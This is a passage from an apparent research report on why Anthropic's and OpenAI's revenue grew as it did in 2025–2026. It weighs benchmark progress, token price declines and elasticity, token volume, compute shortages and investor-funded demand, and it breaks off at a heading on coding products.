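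Summer holidays are another possible cause, since most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models each month. A weak August and September followed by a strong October fits this explanation. But there was no comparable pause in 2025, when the run rate rose from more than $5 billion in August to nearly $7 billion in October. Faster growth that year may have hidden a seasonal dip, but holidays alone are unlikely to have cut growth from 144% to 47%.

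Competition is a better-supported explanation. Mills reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled between July and late September, and businesses are also Anthropic's main customers. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate work.

If customers had only switched from one company to the other, the two companies' combined revenue would have kept growing at the same rate. You and Bye estimate that combined revenue took around four months to double after the end of March. At that pace, it would have risen by 30% to 40% between the August reading and the end of September. The actual rise was 15% if OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion, or 34% if it was $70 billion, which would mean no slowdown. The $50 billion figure fits OpenAI's accounts better, so demand for the two companies' products probably slowed, and switching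 explains only part of Anthropic's weaker growth. These calculations compare reports from slightly different dates, and You and Bye warn against taking such short-term rates literally.

The quality of Anthropic's models may also have mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that data retention terms put some customers off another model, Fable, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected a strong fourth quarter because he considered the new Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. October's 14% rise is consistent with that forecast, but one month of data is too little to separate the effect of a better model from that of the holidays ending.

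If Mowshowitz is right, benchmark scores poorly predicted what customers would pay for during these months. Opus 4.7 scored slightly above Anthropic's earlier AECI trend, but users did not like it. Customers also compare a model with its current rivals, so a developer can lose business while its own scores rise if another developer improves faster or charges less.

### Comparison with earlier technology companies

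You and Bye conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. Exponential View observes that growth at traditional software companies usually peaks and then levels off within one or two years of finding a market. Anthropic's revenue run rate reached about $1 billion at the end of 2024. It grew ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026.

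The comparison by You and Bye shows that this growth is unusual, but not by how much it exceeds the previous record, because they give no company-by-company figures for earlier firms. They put recent growth at mature technology giants at 20% to 30% a year. Some large cloud businesses now grow faster. Ehsan reports third-quarter growth of 39% at Amazon's cloud division, which had revenue of $46 billion in the quarter, and 103% at Google's. Both sell computing power to AI developers, so their growth comes partly from the same boom.

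Anthropic's revenue grew faster than the company expected. In October 2025, according to Newsmax, it planned for a run rate of $20 billion by the end of 2026, with $26 billion as the best case. Its run rate passed three times the best case two months before the end of 2026.

Revenue growth at these rates has to end fairly soon. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's entire world economy in about six years, though they do not offer this as a forecast. A time horizon has no such limit, because its definition sets no maximum task length. If the time horizon keeps growing at its present pace, revenue will eventually grow more slowly than it does.

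### Revenue growth beside the benchmark rates

Combined revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the end of 2025, which is 3.8x a year, or a doubling every 6.3 months. The time horizon grew faster over roughly the same period. METR measured 17x a year for models since 2024, and later estimates by other groups are mostly 6x to 8x, which means the horizon doubled every three to four and a half months. METR's figure for models since 2019 is 3.6x a year, very close to the rate for revenue, but that period begins when the commercial market for language models barely existed.

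Closer matches are easy to find, but there is reason to distrust them, because so many rates have been published on each side that some pair was bound to agree. The combined series grew at 7.5x a year in early 2026, near the 7x that corresponds to the recent rise in the ECI. Anthropic's 9.4x and 11.9x fall between the later estimates of horizon growth and METR's 17x.

Changes in the pace of growth are more informative. Combined revenue growth sped up from 3.1x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and 7.5x in early 2026, while the ECI rose by about the same number of points a year throughout. New customers may account for the difference, or the same gain in points may have become worth more once coding agents were good enough to use every day. Anthropic's record looks at first more like evidence that revenue growth follows benchmark progress. METR dates the faster rise in Anthropic's AECI scores from October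 2025, and the company's revenue growth jumped in the following quarter.

Anthropic's revenue growth then fell in the third quarter of 2026, while scores kept rising at the faster rate in the models it finished training between July and October. Customers could not yet buy the unreleased models, so revenue may follow internal scores only after a delay. The fall in growth therefore does not show that higher scores had stopped raising revenue, and comparisons over a few months should use released models.

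Benchmarks are also too imprecise to test the connection quarter by quarter. The uncertainty in a single ECI score can exceed half a year of progress, so Anthropic's revenue growth can slow from a pace of 35x a year in one quarter to 4.6x a year in the next without any change that the ECI could detect.

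## Falling token prices and the volume of use

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7x in 2025. If all of it had come from token sales, customers would have used 4.7 times as many tokens at an unchanged average price, or 47 times as many if the price had fallen tenfold. Published estimates of how fast prices fall range from 7% a year to 900x a year.

### Why the average price hardly moves

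*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines prices and use on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can use hundreds of models. The lowest price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. But the average price OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly level through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens (the text a model reads) and $2 to $4 per million output tokens (the text it writes).

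Both findings hold because customers moved to better models. Developers of proprietary models rarely change a model's price after launch and tend to charge about the same for its successor. Anthropic charged nearly identical prices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Those customers got a better model, but their token use and bills didn't change much.

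Prices in 2026 fit the same pattern. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that itemizes the AI work used to produce it, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At three input tokens for each output token, that averages $4.00 per million tokens. At the same ratio, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o cost $4.38.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.1 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones. Among flagship models, time explains only 3% of the variation in price, partly because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

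Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone may host, cost about 90% less than proprietary models with similar benchmark scores, yet accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens used on OpenRouter in December 2025. Benchmarks may not measure some qualities that customers pay for, or customers may distrust open models for reasons such as privacy or weaker support.

### Why the price studies disagree

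Epoch AI measures how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls. It tracked the cheapest model that matched each of 21 milestones, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat its score for $0.12. Epoch AI's fitted trend for this milestone is a fall of 40x a year, although the first and last prices alone give 27x. Across all milestones, the rates range from 9x to 900x a year, with a median of about 50x.

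That median depends heavily on short records. Recalculating the rates from Epoch AI's price table gives a median of about 16x a year for the eleven milestones with more than 15 months of prices, and about 200x for the ten with less. The 900x rate extrapolates a steep initial drop over seven months in 2024 to a full year. The short records are also the most recent, so prices may really have started to fall faster. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the fastest declines will last.

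Even the method of fitting a trend line can change the estimate of how fast costs fall. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fits three lines to the same cost data from Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark. The halving time is 2.43 months if the scatter is treated as error in the costs, 1.03 months if it is treated as error in the dates, and 1.41 months if it is treated as error in both. At those rates, costs would fall by factors of about 31, 3,200 and 365 a year, respectively.

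*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes about 3x of that to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the algorithmic estimate as 3.22x, with a 90% interval from 1.54x to 6.75x. Raw prices fall faster than better algorithms alone would explain because hardware improves, sellers change their margins, and developers spend more on training so that a small model can do a large one's work. By one estimate, using 10 to 100 times more computing power in training cuts the computing power needed per use about tenfold. A lower price per token can therefore reflect higher spending on training.

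*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds much slower declines using two kinds of price index. A matched-model index tracks the price of each model after launch. A hedonic index tracks the price of a given level of quality, using an estimate of how much price depends on quality. If a developer replaces a $10 model with a much better one at the same price, the matched-model index stays flat while the hedonic index falls. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year and the hedonic index fell about 40% a year. The average list price rose over the same period, so the whole hedonic decline came from better models.

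A 40% annual fall makes a given quality 1.7x cheaper each year, compared with Epoch AI's 50x. Epoch AI follows only the cheapest models, but this seems to explain little of the gap, because when Zhu followed only the cheapest models above a fixed level of ability, prices fell 1.6x or 2.3x a year, depending on the level. Timing probably matters more. Epoch AI's records begin when a score is first reached and still expensive, whereas 14 models already exceeded Zhu's lower level at the start of his data. His index also counts every listing equally, which can reduce the measured decline. In a test on 56 models that OpenRouter's customers used in 2025, prices fell 7x a year with equal weights and about 22x when weighted by use.

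Zhu's result depends on the spacing of his ability scale, much as percentage growth in the ECI depends on where Epoch AI set the zero. He suspected that answers to six of his ten main benchmarks had leaked into training data. Leaving them out barely changed the ranking of models but slowed the hedonic price decline to between 29% and 32% a year.

Epoch AI's and Zhu's rates are for tokens, but customers care about the cost of a finished task. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in a study for Epoch AI that Zhu discusses, estimate that the cost per task at a given level of performance has fallen about 13x a year since 2023. Zhu's first version also reported a per-task result, which he withdrew in November. That result relied on token counts that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and none of his estimates could distinguish a rise from a fall.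 His data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, too few to test it.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Fall in price, factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model at a fixed score, per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9x to 900x, median about 50x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a benchmark at a given performance | To 2025 | 5x to 10x |
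| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given performance, per task | Since 2023 | About 13x |
| Zhu, hedonic index | All listed models at constant quality, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7x (1.1x to 2.4x) |
| Zhu, matched-model index | The same models over time, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07x |

### How a price fall changes revenue

Price elasticity, written ε, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price *P*, then

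use = *A* × *P*^(−ε)

where *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of customers and what the models can do. Multiplying use by price gives

revenue = *A* × *P*^(1−ε)

If the price falls to a tenth and *A* stays the same, use rises by a factor of 10^ε and revenue changes by a factor of 10^(ε−1).

| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Revenue after a tenfold price fall |
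|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 0.32x |
| 1 | 10x | 1x |
| 1.5 | 32x | 3.2x |

An elasticity above 1 is the condition for the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use raises total spending on it.

The formula can also be used to estimate growth in *A* from changes in revenue and price. If prices fell tenfold in 2025 while revenue grew 4.7x, *A* must have grown 15x if the elasticity was 0.5, but only 1.5x if it was 1.5. More capable models raise revenue mainly through *A*, so the same revenue growth could reflect a very large increase in demand at a given price or a modest one.

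This ambiguity mostly disappears if *P* is the price customers paid per token. That price hardly moved, so almost all revenue growth came from *A*, whatever the elasticity. A quality-adjusted price already treats better models as a price fall, so including them in *A* would count them twice.

Cheaper tokens cannot account for the revenue surge of 2026, unless OpenAI and Anthropic gave large discounts that do not appear in list prices. Their combined revenue grew 3.5x between the end of 2025 and August 2026, while Zhu's index of quality-adjusted prices did not fall between January and July. Even the largest fall within Zhu's interval, 17%, would have raised revenue by only 10%, assuming an elasticity of 1.5.

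### Measured elasticities

Several companies often sell the same open model at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues used these differences to measure elasticity. Across their 32,539 daily observations of price and use, a simple comparison of all models gave an elasticity of 0.55, but this estimate is biased because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing sellers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between sellers and for each model's daily changes in popularity gave 1.11.

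The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the elasticity could plausibly lie between about 0.7 and 1.5. A tenfold price fall would halve revenue at the low end of that range and more than triple it at the high end.

Even an elasticity of 1.11 is too high for the market as a whole. When one seller cuts its price, it attracts customers who were already using the same model elsewhere, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also favours cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response involves no decision by a customer. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of total demand is substantially smaller, which would put it below 1. Price cuts across the whole market therefore probably reduce revenue in the short run.

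*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic. Some very cheap and fast models are an exception, because developers built them into so many products that total use rose sharply. But the study compares models that differ in quality as well as price, so it cannot isolate the effect of price.

Neither study measures the long-run elasticity of total demand, which matters more for growth over several years. A company may need months to redesign its software around cheap tokens, and a day's price change does not capture that response. Token use has grown greatly as the price of a given level of ability fell, but models also improved and gained customers over the same period. The long-run elasticity could therefore be well above 1 or still below it.

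### How fast token use is growing

Google publishes the clearest recent series on token use. It counts the tokens that pass through Google's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call Google's models.

| Date | Google's API tokens per minute | Equivalent in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 0.3 quadrillion |
| July 2026 | 22 billion | 0.95 quadrillion |
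| October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | 1.4 quadrillion |

Google's API traffic grew about 4.6x in a year, doubling every five and a half months. Growth was steady: traffic rose 40% in the latest quarter, equivalent to 3.8x a year. The figures come from Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter* (2025), DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* and Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026).

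Microsoft's service for renting models on Azure processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, and OpenRouter processed slightly more than that over most of 2025. At its October 2025 rate, Google's API processed as many in ten days. Many of OpenRouter's customers are young software companies, and nearly half of their tokens go to programming. Much of the evidence on elasticity and on prices actually paid therefore comes from a small and unusual part of the market.

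Google's token growth is close to the 5.6x growth in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined recognized revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026, though the comparison is rough because these are different companies. If the average price paid had fallen 10x or 50x, token use should have grown 10 or 50 times as much as revenue, far more than Google's figures show. Shortages may have held token use back, since *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

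### More tokens for the same task

Token counts can rise without any more work getting done. A chatbot may answer a question after reading it once. An agent works in many steps, such as opening a file, editing it and running a test, and at each step the model typically reads the whole record of the work so far. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens to that record, the model reads

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

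tokens in total. With 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the record ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.55 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Agents that take on longer tasks can therefore increase token use much faster than the length of the tasks.

Developers charge much less for rereading text than for reading it the first time. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Sol to read text and store it in a cache, and $0.20 per million to read it again. Reading the 2.55 million tokens in the example would cost about $0.74, or $0.29 per million, which is a seventh of the ordinary input price. A customer who switches from chat to agents can therefore pay far less per token even if prices don't change. Demirer and colleagues could not observe cached tokens, so the average price paid probably fell more than their data suggest.

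*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured how tokens and costs were divided between input and output when the model Kimi K3 worked on coding tasks. With the model set to think briefly, cached input, which is text the agent rereads, made up 90% of tokens but 27% of the cost. Output made up under 4% of tokens but 54% of the cost, because an output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. If the agent had reread twice as much text, its token count would have risen by 90% and its cost by 27%.

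Reasoning models also add tokens by writing out long intermediate steps, which developers bill as output. Whether these steps help depends on the task. In the same study, Kimi K3 solved four of five coding tasks nearly every time under most conditions, so more thinking could hardly improve the results. But on one of those tasks, when it was given only the original bug report, its success rate rose from 47% with brief thinking to 99% with longer thinking. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use varied greatly between attempts and that attempts using more tokens did not succeed more often.

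The choice of model and set-up can change the bill even more. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), one data-analysis task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with the open model GLM, at list prices from October 2026. Having several agents share the work multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes an example from Epoch AI. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million.

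The cost of the best available results has nevertheless risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running frontier models on benchmarks becomes 3x to 18x more expensive each year. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, has argued that reasoning models add a lasting cost to each use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that he looked only at models that were the best available at release, and that other models soon match their performance more cheaply. A customer who always wants the best results may therefore spend more every year even as the cost of a fixed task falls.

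### How revenue and token counts mislead

These effects distort both series as signs of what AI systems can do, but in different directions.

| Change | Token counts | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Customers move to a better model at the same price | Understate progress | Understates progress |
| A given ability gets cheaper | Overstate progress, as use rises | Understates it if the elasticity is below 1, overstates it if above |
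| Agents reread more text | Strongly overstate progress | Overstates it slightly |
| Models think for longer without better results | Overstate progress | Overstates it |
| Newer models need fewer tokens for a task | Understate progress | Understates it, unless each token costs more |

Revenue is a better guide than token volume because cached text inflates it much less and customers have some reason to stop paying for tokens that achieve nothing. The second reason is weaker for subscriptions sold below cost, because their users do not pay for each extra token.

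Economists usually correct revenue for price changes by multiplying its growth by the fall in price at constant quality. For 2025, Zhu's hedonic index shows a fall of about 2.2x, which turns revenue growth of 4.7x into growth of about 10x in quality-adjusted output. Gundlach and colleagues' rate of price decline gives 24x to 47x, and Epoch AI's median rate gives 235x. The lowest figure is the most plausible, because the higher rates track the cheapest way to reach a given score, and most revenue comes from customers who did not choose the cheapest option. METR's time horizon grew 7x to 17x a year over similar periods, so the choice of price index alone can determine whether AI output appears to have grown faster or slower than the benchmarks.

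## Limits on computing capacity and demand paid for by investors

Correcting revenue for price changes still assumes that customers could buy as much AI as they wanted and that they paid with their own earnings. In 2025 and 2026, developers often had too few chips to serve everyone, which reduced revenue, while some customers paid with investors' money, which increased it.

### How a shortage of chips changes revenue growth

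Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so it can't add chips cheaply when demand surprises it. In any one quarter, roughly,

revenue = price × the smaller of demand and capacity

with demand and capacity both counted in tokens. While capacity is the smaller of the two, revenue follows the arrival of chips, and a more useful model brings in more money only if the developer charges more for it. New chips then let in all the waiting customers at once. In the invented example below, demand grows 20% every quarter, the price stays the same, and a large data centre opens in the fourth quarter.

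| Quarter | Demand | Capacity | Revenue | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | 120 | 105 | 105 | 5% |
| 3 | 144 | 110 | 110 | 5% |
| 4 | 173 | 220 | 173 | 57% |
| 5 | 207 | 220 | 207 | 20% |

Someone who saw only the revenue might attribute the 57% jump to a new model and the next quarter's slowdown to 20% to customers losing interest. Anthropic's growth followed a similar pattern, with a surge in early 2026 and a slowdown in the third quarter.

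A chip shortage can also keep an improvement from showing up in revenue. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the cost of a task to customers by about 40% while preserving the company's margins, which implies that serving a task also became about 40% cheaper. If serving costs are proportional to chip time and the chips were already fully used, customers would get about two-thirds more tasks done at 60% of the earlier price per task, and Anthropic's revenue would not change.

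### Evidence of shortages

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2025 that three months of rapid user growth had stretched the company's computing power to its limit, according to Ferra.ru's *Вычислительные мощности не справляются со спросом на ИИ* (2025). By late 2025 Anthropic was running out of computing power again. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that the company could not meet demand for its coding agent, Claude Code, and had to impose limits. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment".

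A developer without enough chips can pay more for extra capacity, limit use or make new customers wait, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones.

Chip rental prices suggest that the shortage extended beyond Anthropic. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, they usually fall about 30% a year as chips improve, but they rose 30% in four months in early 2026. That left them about 46% above where the usual decline would have put them. Rental prices are useful evidence because they depend on what many buyers will pay, whereas a developer has an interest in telling investors that demand exceeds supply. But four months is a short period, and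 Todd allows that coding agents may have caused a temporary spike.

Token prices fell later in the year. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. A seller that is turning customers away has little reason to cut prices, so OpenAI may have had spare capacity by the summer. Competition and lower serving costs could also explain the cuts, and Anthropic was still buying expensive short-term capacity when it lowered its prices.

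Anthropic also faced delays and interruptions unrelated to chip supply. The Indian Express reports that the company delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, a software executive says that an order to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's top models in the summer of 2026 led the company to switch them off for everyone. Such shutdowns reduce revenue even when customers want the product and chips are available to run it.

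### Whether new chips caused Anthropic's surge

Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose 3.8x, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 14x. Spending therefore fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. If revenue per dollar of spending had stayed the same, revenue would also have grown only 3.8x, so more capacity explains only part of the growth.

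The gap is wider for spending on the computing power that serves paying customers. Tom's Hardware puts that spending at $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 and $2.38 billion a year later, so revenue per dollar of serving cost rose sixfold, from $1.14 to $6.84. More efficient software, fuller use of each chip and customers' willingness to pay for better models could all have contributed. The shortage may have too, since Anthropic could not spend money serving customers it had no chips for.

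Anthropic used at most 27% of its computing budget to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Moving a tenth of the total budget from research to customers would have raised serving capacity by more than a third. Anthropic's revenue therefore depended on how it divided its chips as well as how many it had.

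Quarterly figures allow a closer check. The costs in this table are differences between totals reported by Financial Express (*Anthropic revised S-1*), thezvi and UA.News (*Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*).

| Quarter | Computing cost | Growth in computing cost | Growth in revenue | Computing cost as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $2.0 billion | | | 148% |
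| Q4 2025 | $2.9 billion | 43% | 48% | 142% |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | 15% | 132% | 71% |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | 67% | 144% | 48% |
| Q3 2026 | $9.8 billion | 76% | 47% | 58% |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, at the start of the surge, while its computing costs rose only about 15%. Unless the company moved a large share of its chips from research to customers, something other than added capacity caused most of that growth, most likely the spread of capable coding agents. New chips could have contributed more in the second quarter, when computing costs rose by two-thirds.

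The third quarter is harder to interpret. Computing costs grew faster than revenue, which could mean that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation, a possibility raised in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. But costs overstate the growth in capacity when the added chips are more expensive than the rest. If short-term computing power cost twice as much as the rest, and Anthropic had bought none of it in the second quarter, capacity would have grown only about 31%, less than revenue. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, say that Anthropic buys short-term computing power when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. That is hard to reconcile with saturation, though Anthropic may have wanted the chips for research.

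### How investors' money becomes revenue

In the simplest case, investors fund a start-up that spends the money on AI. Suppose a start-up collects $20 million from its customers, raises $30 million from venture capitalists and spends $40 million on Claude. Anthropic books $40 million of revenue, but the start-up's customers have paid for at most half of it. If the venture capital runs out before the start-up can raise its prices, Anthropic loses revenue even though Claude is as useful as before. The coding start-up Cursor was one of Anthropic's biggest customers in mid-2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*.

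Investors can also subsidize users through the developer. If a subscription costs $20 a month and serving the subscriber costs $30, investors cover the other $10. The developer books only the $20 the customer paid, so the subsidy inflates use more than revenue. It raises revenue only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Free use adds to token counts but not to revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026.

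Subsidized subscriptions cannot account for much of Anthropic's recent revenue, because about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid according to use. Across all paying customers, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving them, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Some heavy subscribers may still have cost more to serve than they paid.

OpenAI is more exposed, because ChatGPT subscriptions made up most of its revenue in late 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. In 2025, its revenue of $13.07 billion covered 38% of its $34 billion in costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those costs include developing new models, so the shortfall does not show that OpenAI sold subscriptions for less than it cost to serve them.

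### Cloud companies as investors, suppliers and sellers

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, Hindustan Times reports, and both have promised more if certain conditions are met. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and more than $120 billion with Google. Critics call such arrangements circular because the money a company invests can come back to it as revenue.

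Circular investment mainly inflates the suppliers' revenue. If Google invests $10 in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Google's chips, Google's cloud division records $10 of sales and Anthropic records none. Anthropic benefits indirectly, because the investment pays for capacity it can use to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue is circular only where an investor also buys Claude for its own use.

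Anthropic had spent little of its investors' cash by the middle of 2026. It had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted in thezvi. The $9.4 billion difference is less than the roughly $16 billion it spent on computing between January 2025 and June 2026, so customers' payments must have covered a good part of that spending.

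Investors' money may matter more from now on. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic has commitments of $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, compared with an October run rate of $81 billion. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, six technology companies bought $26 billion of them in a separate private sale. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) names them as AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing power. The International Monetary Fund worries that disappointing AI profits would hurt such closely linked companies by lowering their share prices, making their debts harder to repay and depriving them of promised revenue.

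Cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. This figure includes sales to the cloud companies' customers, so it does not show how much Amazon and Google bought themselves. For example, a bank that buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud has its contract with Anthropic, and would have to pay the $100 even if Amazon owned no Anthropic shares.

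Those shares might still affect sales, because they give Amazon and Google a reason to promote Claude over rival models. That would bring Anthropic customers from competitors but add little to total spending on AI. The cloud companies' cut of these sales is also growing. Reuters calculates that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they kept roughly 35 cents, if they received the whole increase in Anthropic's partner fees.

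### How much demand comes from independent buyers

Todd considers revenue the hardest benchmark to game, because companies that pay more are probably getting something more useful. That argument is strongest when the customers are profitable firms with no stake in an AI developer. If such firms now make up much of the demand, investor funding distorts this measure only slightly.

Anthropic depends less on a few customers than it did in 2025, when two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest together accounted for about 25%, and none exceeded 10%. Spending by customers outside the top five rose 4.4x, from about $3.0 billion in the first quarter (64% of revenue) to $13.4 billion in the third (79%), while spending by the top five rose 2.1x. Excluding the top five, on the assumption that investors funded all their purchases, would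 therefore make Anthropic's growth in 2026 look faster.

Having more customers does not necessarily make demand independent of investors' money, because thousands of smaller customers could also be start-ups living on venture capital. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, including more than 1,900 that brought in at least $1 million and about 250 that brought in at least $10 million. If each spent only the minimum for its group, together they would account for about $5.2 billion, or 15% of revenue in that period. These figures do not show who supplied the rest or whether the buyers were profitable.

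The largest customers known by name are profitable but not independent. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology. Microsoft owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and Meta develops AI itself. Both have since pushed their staff towards in-house tools.

A profitable company can also spend its own money on AI that turns out not to be worth the price. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Some of this spending is experimental, and managers may cut it back. Companies have already begun to cap their engineers' use. The firms with low cost savings may still have benefited from AI if they used it to produce more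 instead of spending less.

The disclosed figures are thus consistent with independent firms making up much of demand, but they do not establish it. Investor-funded sales have an effect on revenue growth that is easier to bound than their effect on the level of revenue, because a constant share of such sales leaves the growth rate unchanged. Anthropic's revenue grew 12x in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the investor-funded share had doubled from 20% to 40% over that year, the rest of its revenue would still have grown 9x. If the share had fallen from 40% to 20%, the rest would have grown 16x.

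### Data that would separate the effects

To measure the effect of capacity, researchers would need to know how much computing power Anthropic and OpenAI reserve for customers each month, how much of it customers use, and how many requests the companies refuse or delay. Capacity is probably the cause if revenue jumps when a data centre opens, with no new model or price change, while demand is probably the cause if revenue jumps after a model release when chips are idle. Token prices would also help, since they should rise in a shortage and fall when there is spare capacity.

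Measuring investor-funded demand would require separate figures for revenue from venture-funded start-ups, profitable companies and the developer's own shareholders. Purchases by Amazon, Google and Microsoft for their own use should be counted separately from sales to their cloud customers. For start-ups that resell AI, the most useful figure would be customer revenue per dollar spent on tokens. A fall in venture funding would be another test, because start-ups would then cut their token spending more than profitable companies would.

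If Anthropic lost the chips it gets through its contracts with SpaceX, the change in its revenue would show how much the supply of chips had been limiting it. At full delivery, the contracts supply chips worth about $3.1 billion a month, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this capacity could disappear before its long-term replacement arrives. Anthropic would then have to serve the same customers with the same models on far fewer chips.

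## Spending on AI in software engineering

Total revenue comes from many kinds of work, most of which the main benchmarks barely cover. Programming is the exception, because METR's tasks come largely from software and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents. If higher scores lead customers to spend more, the effect should be clearest in programming.

### Revenue from coding products

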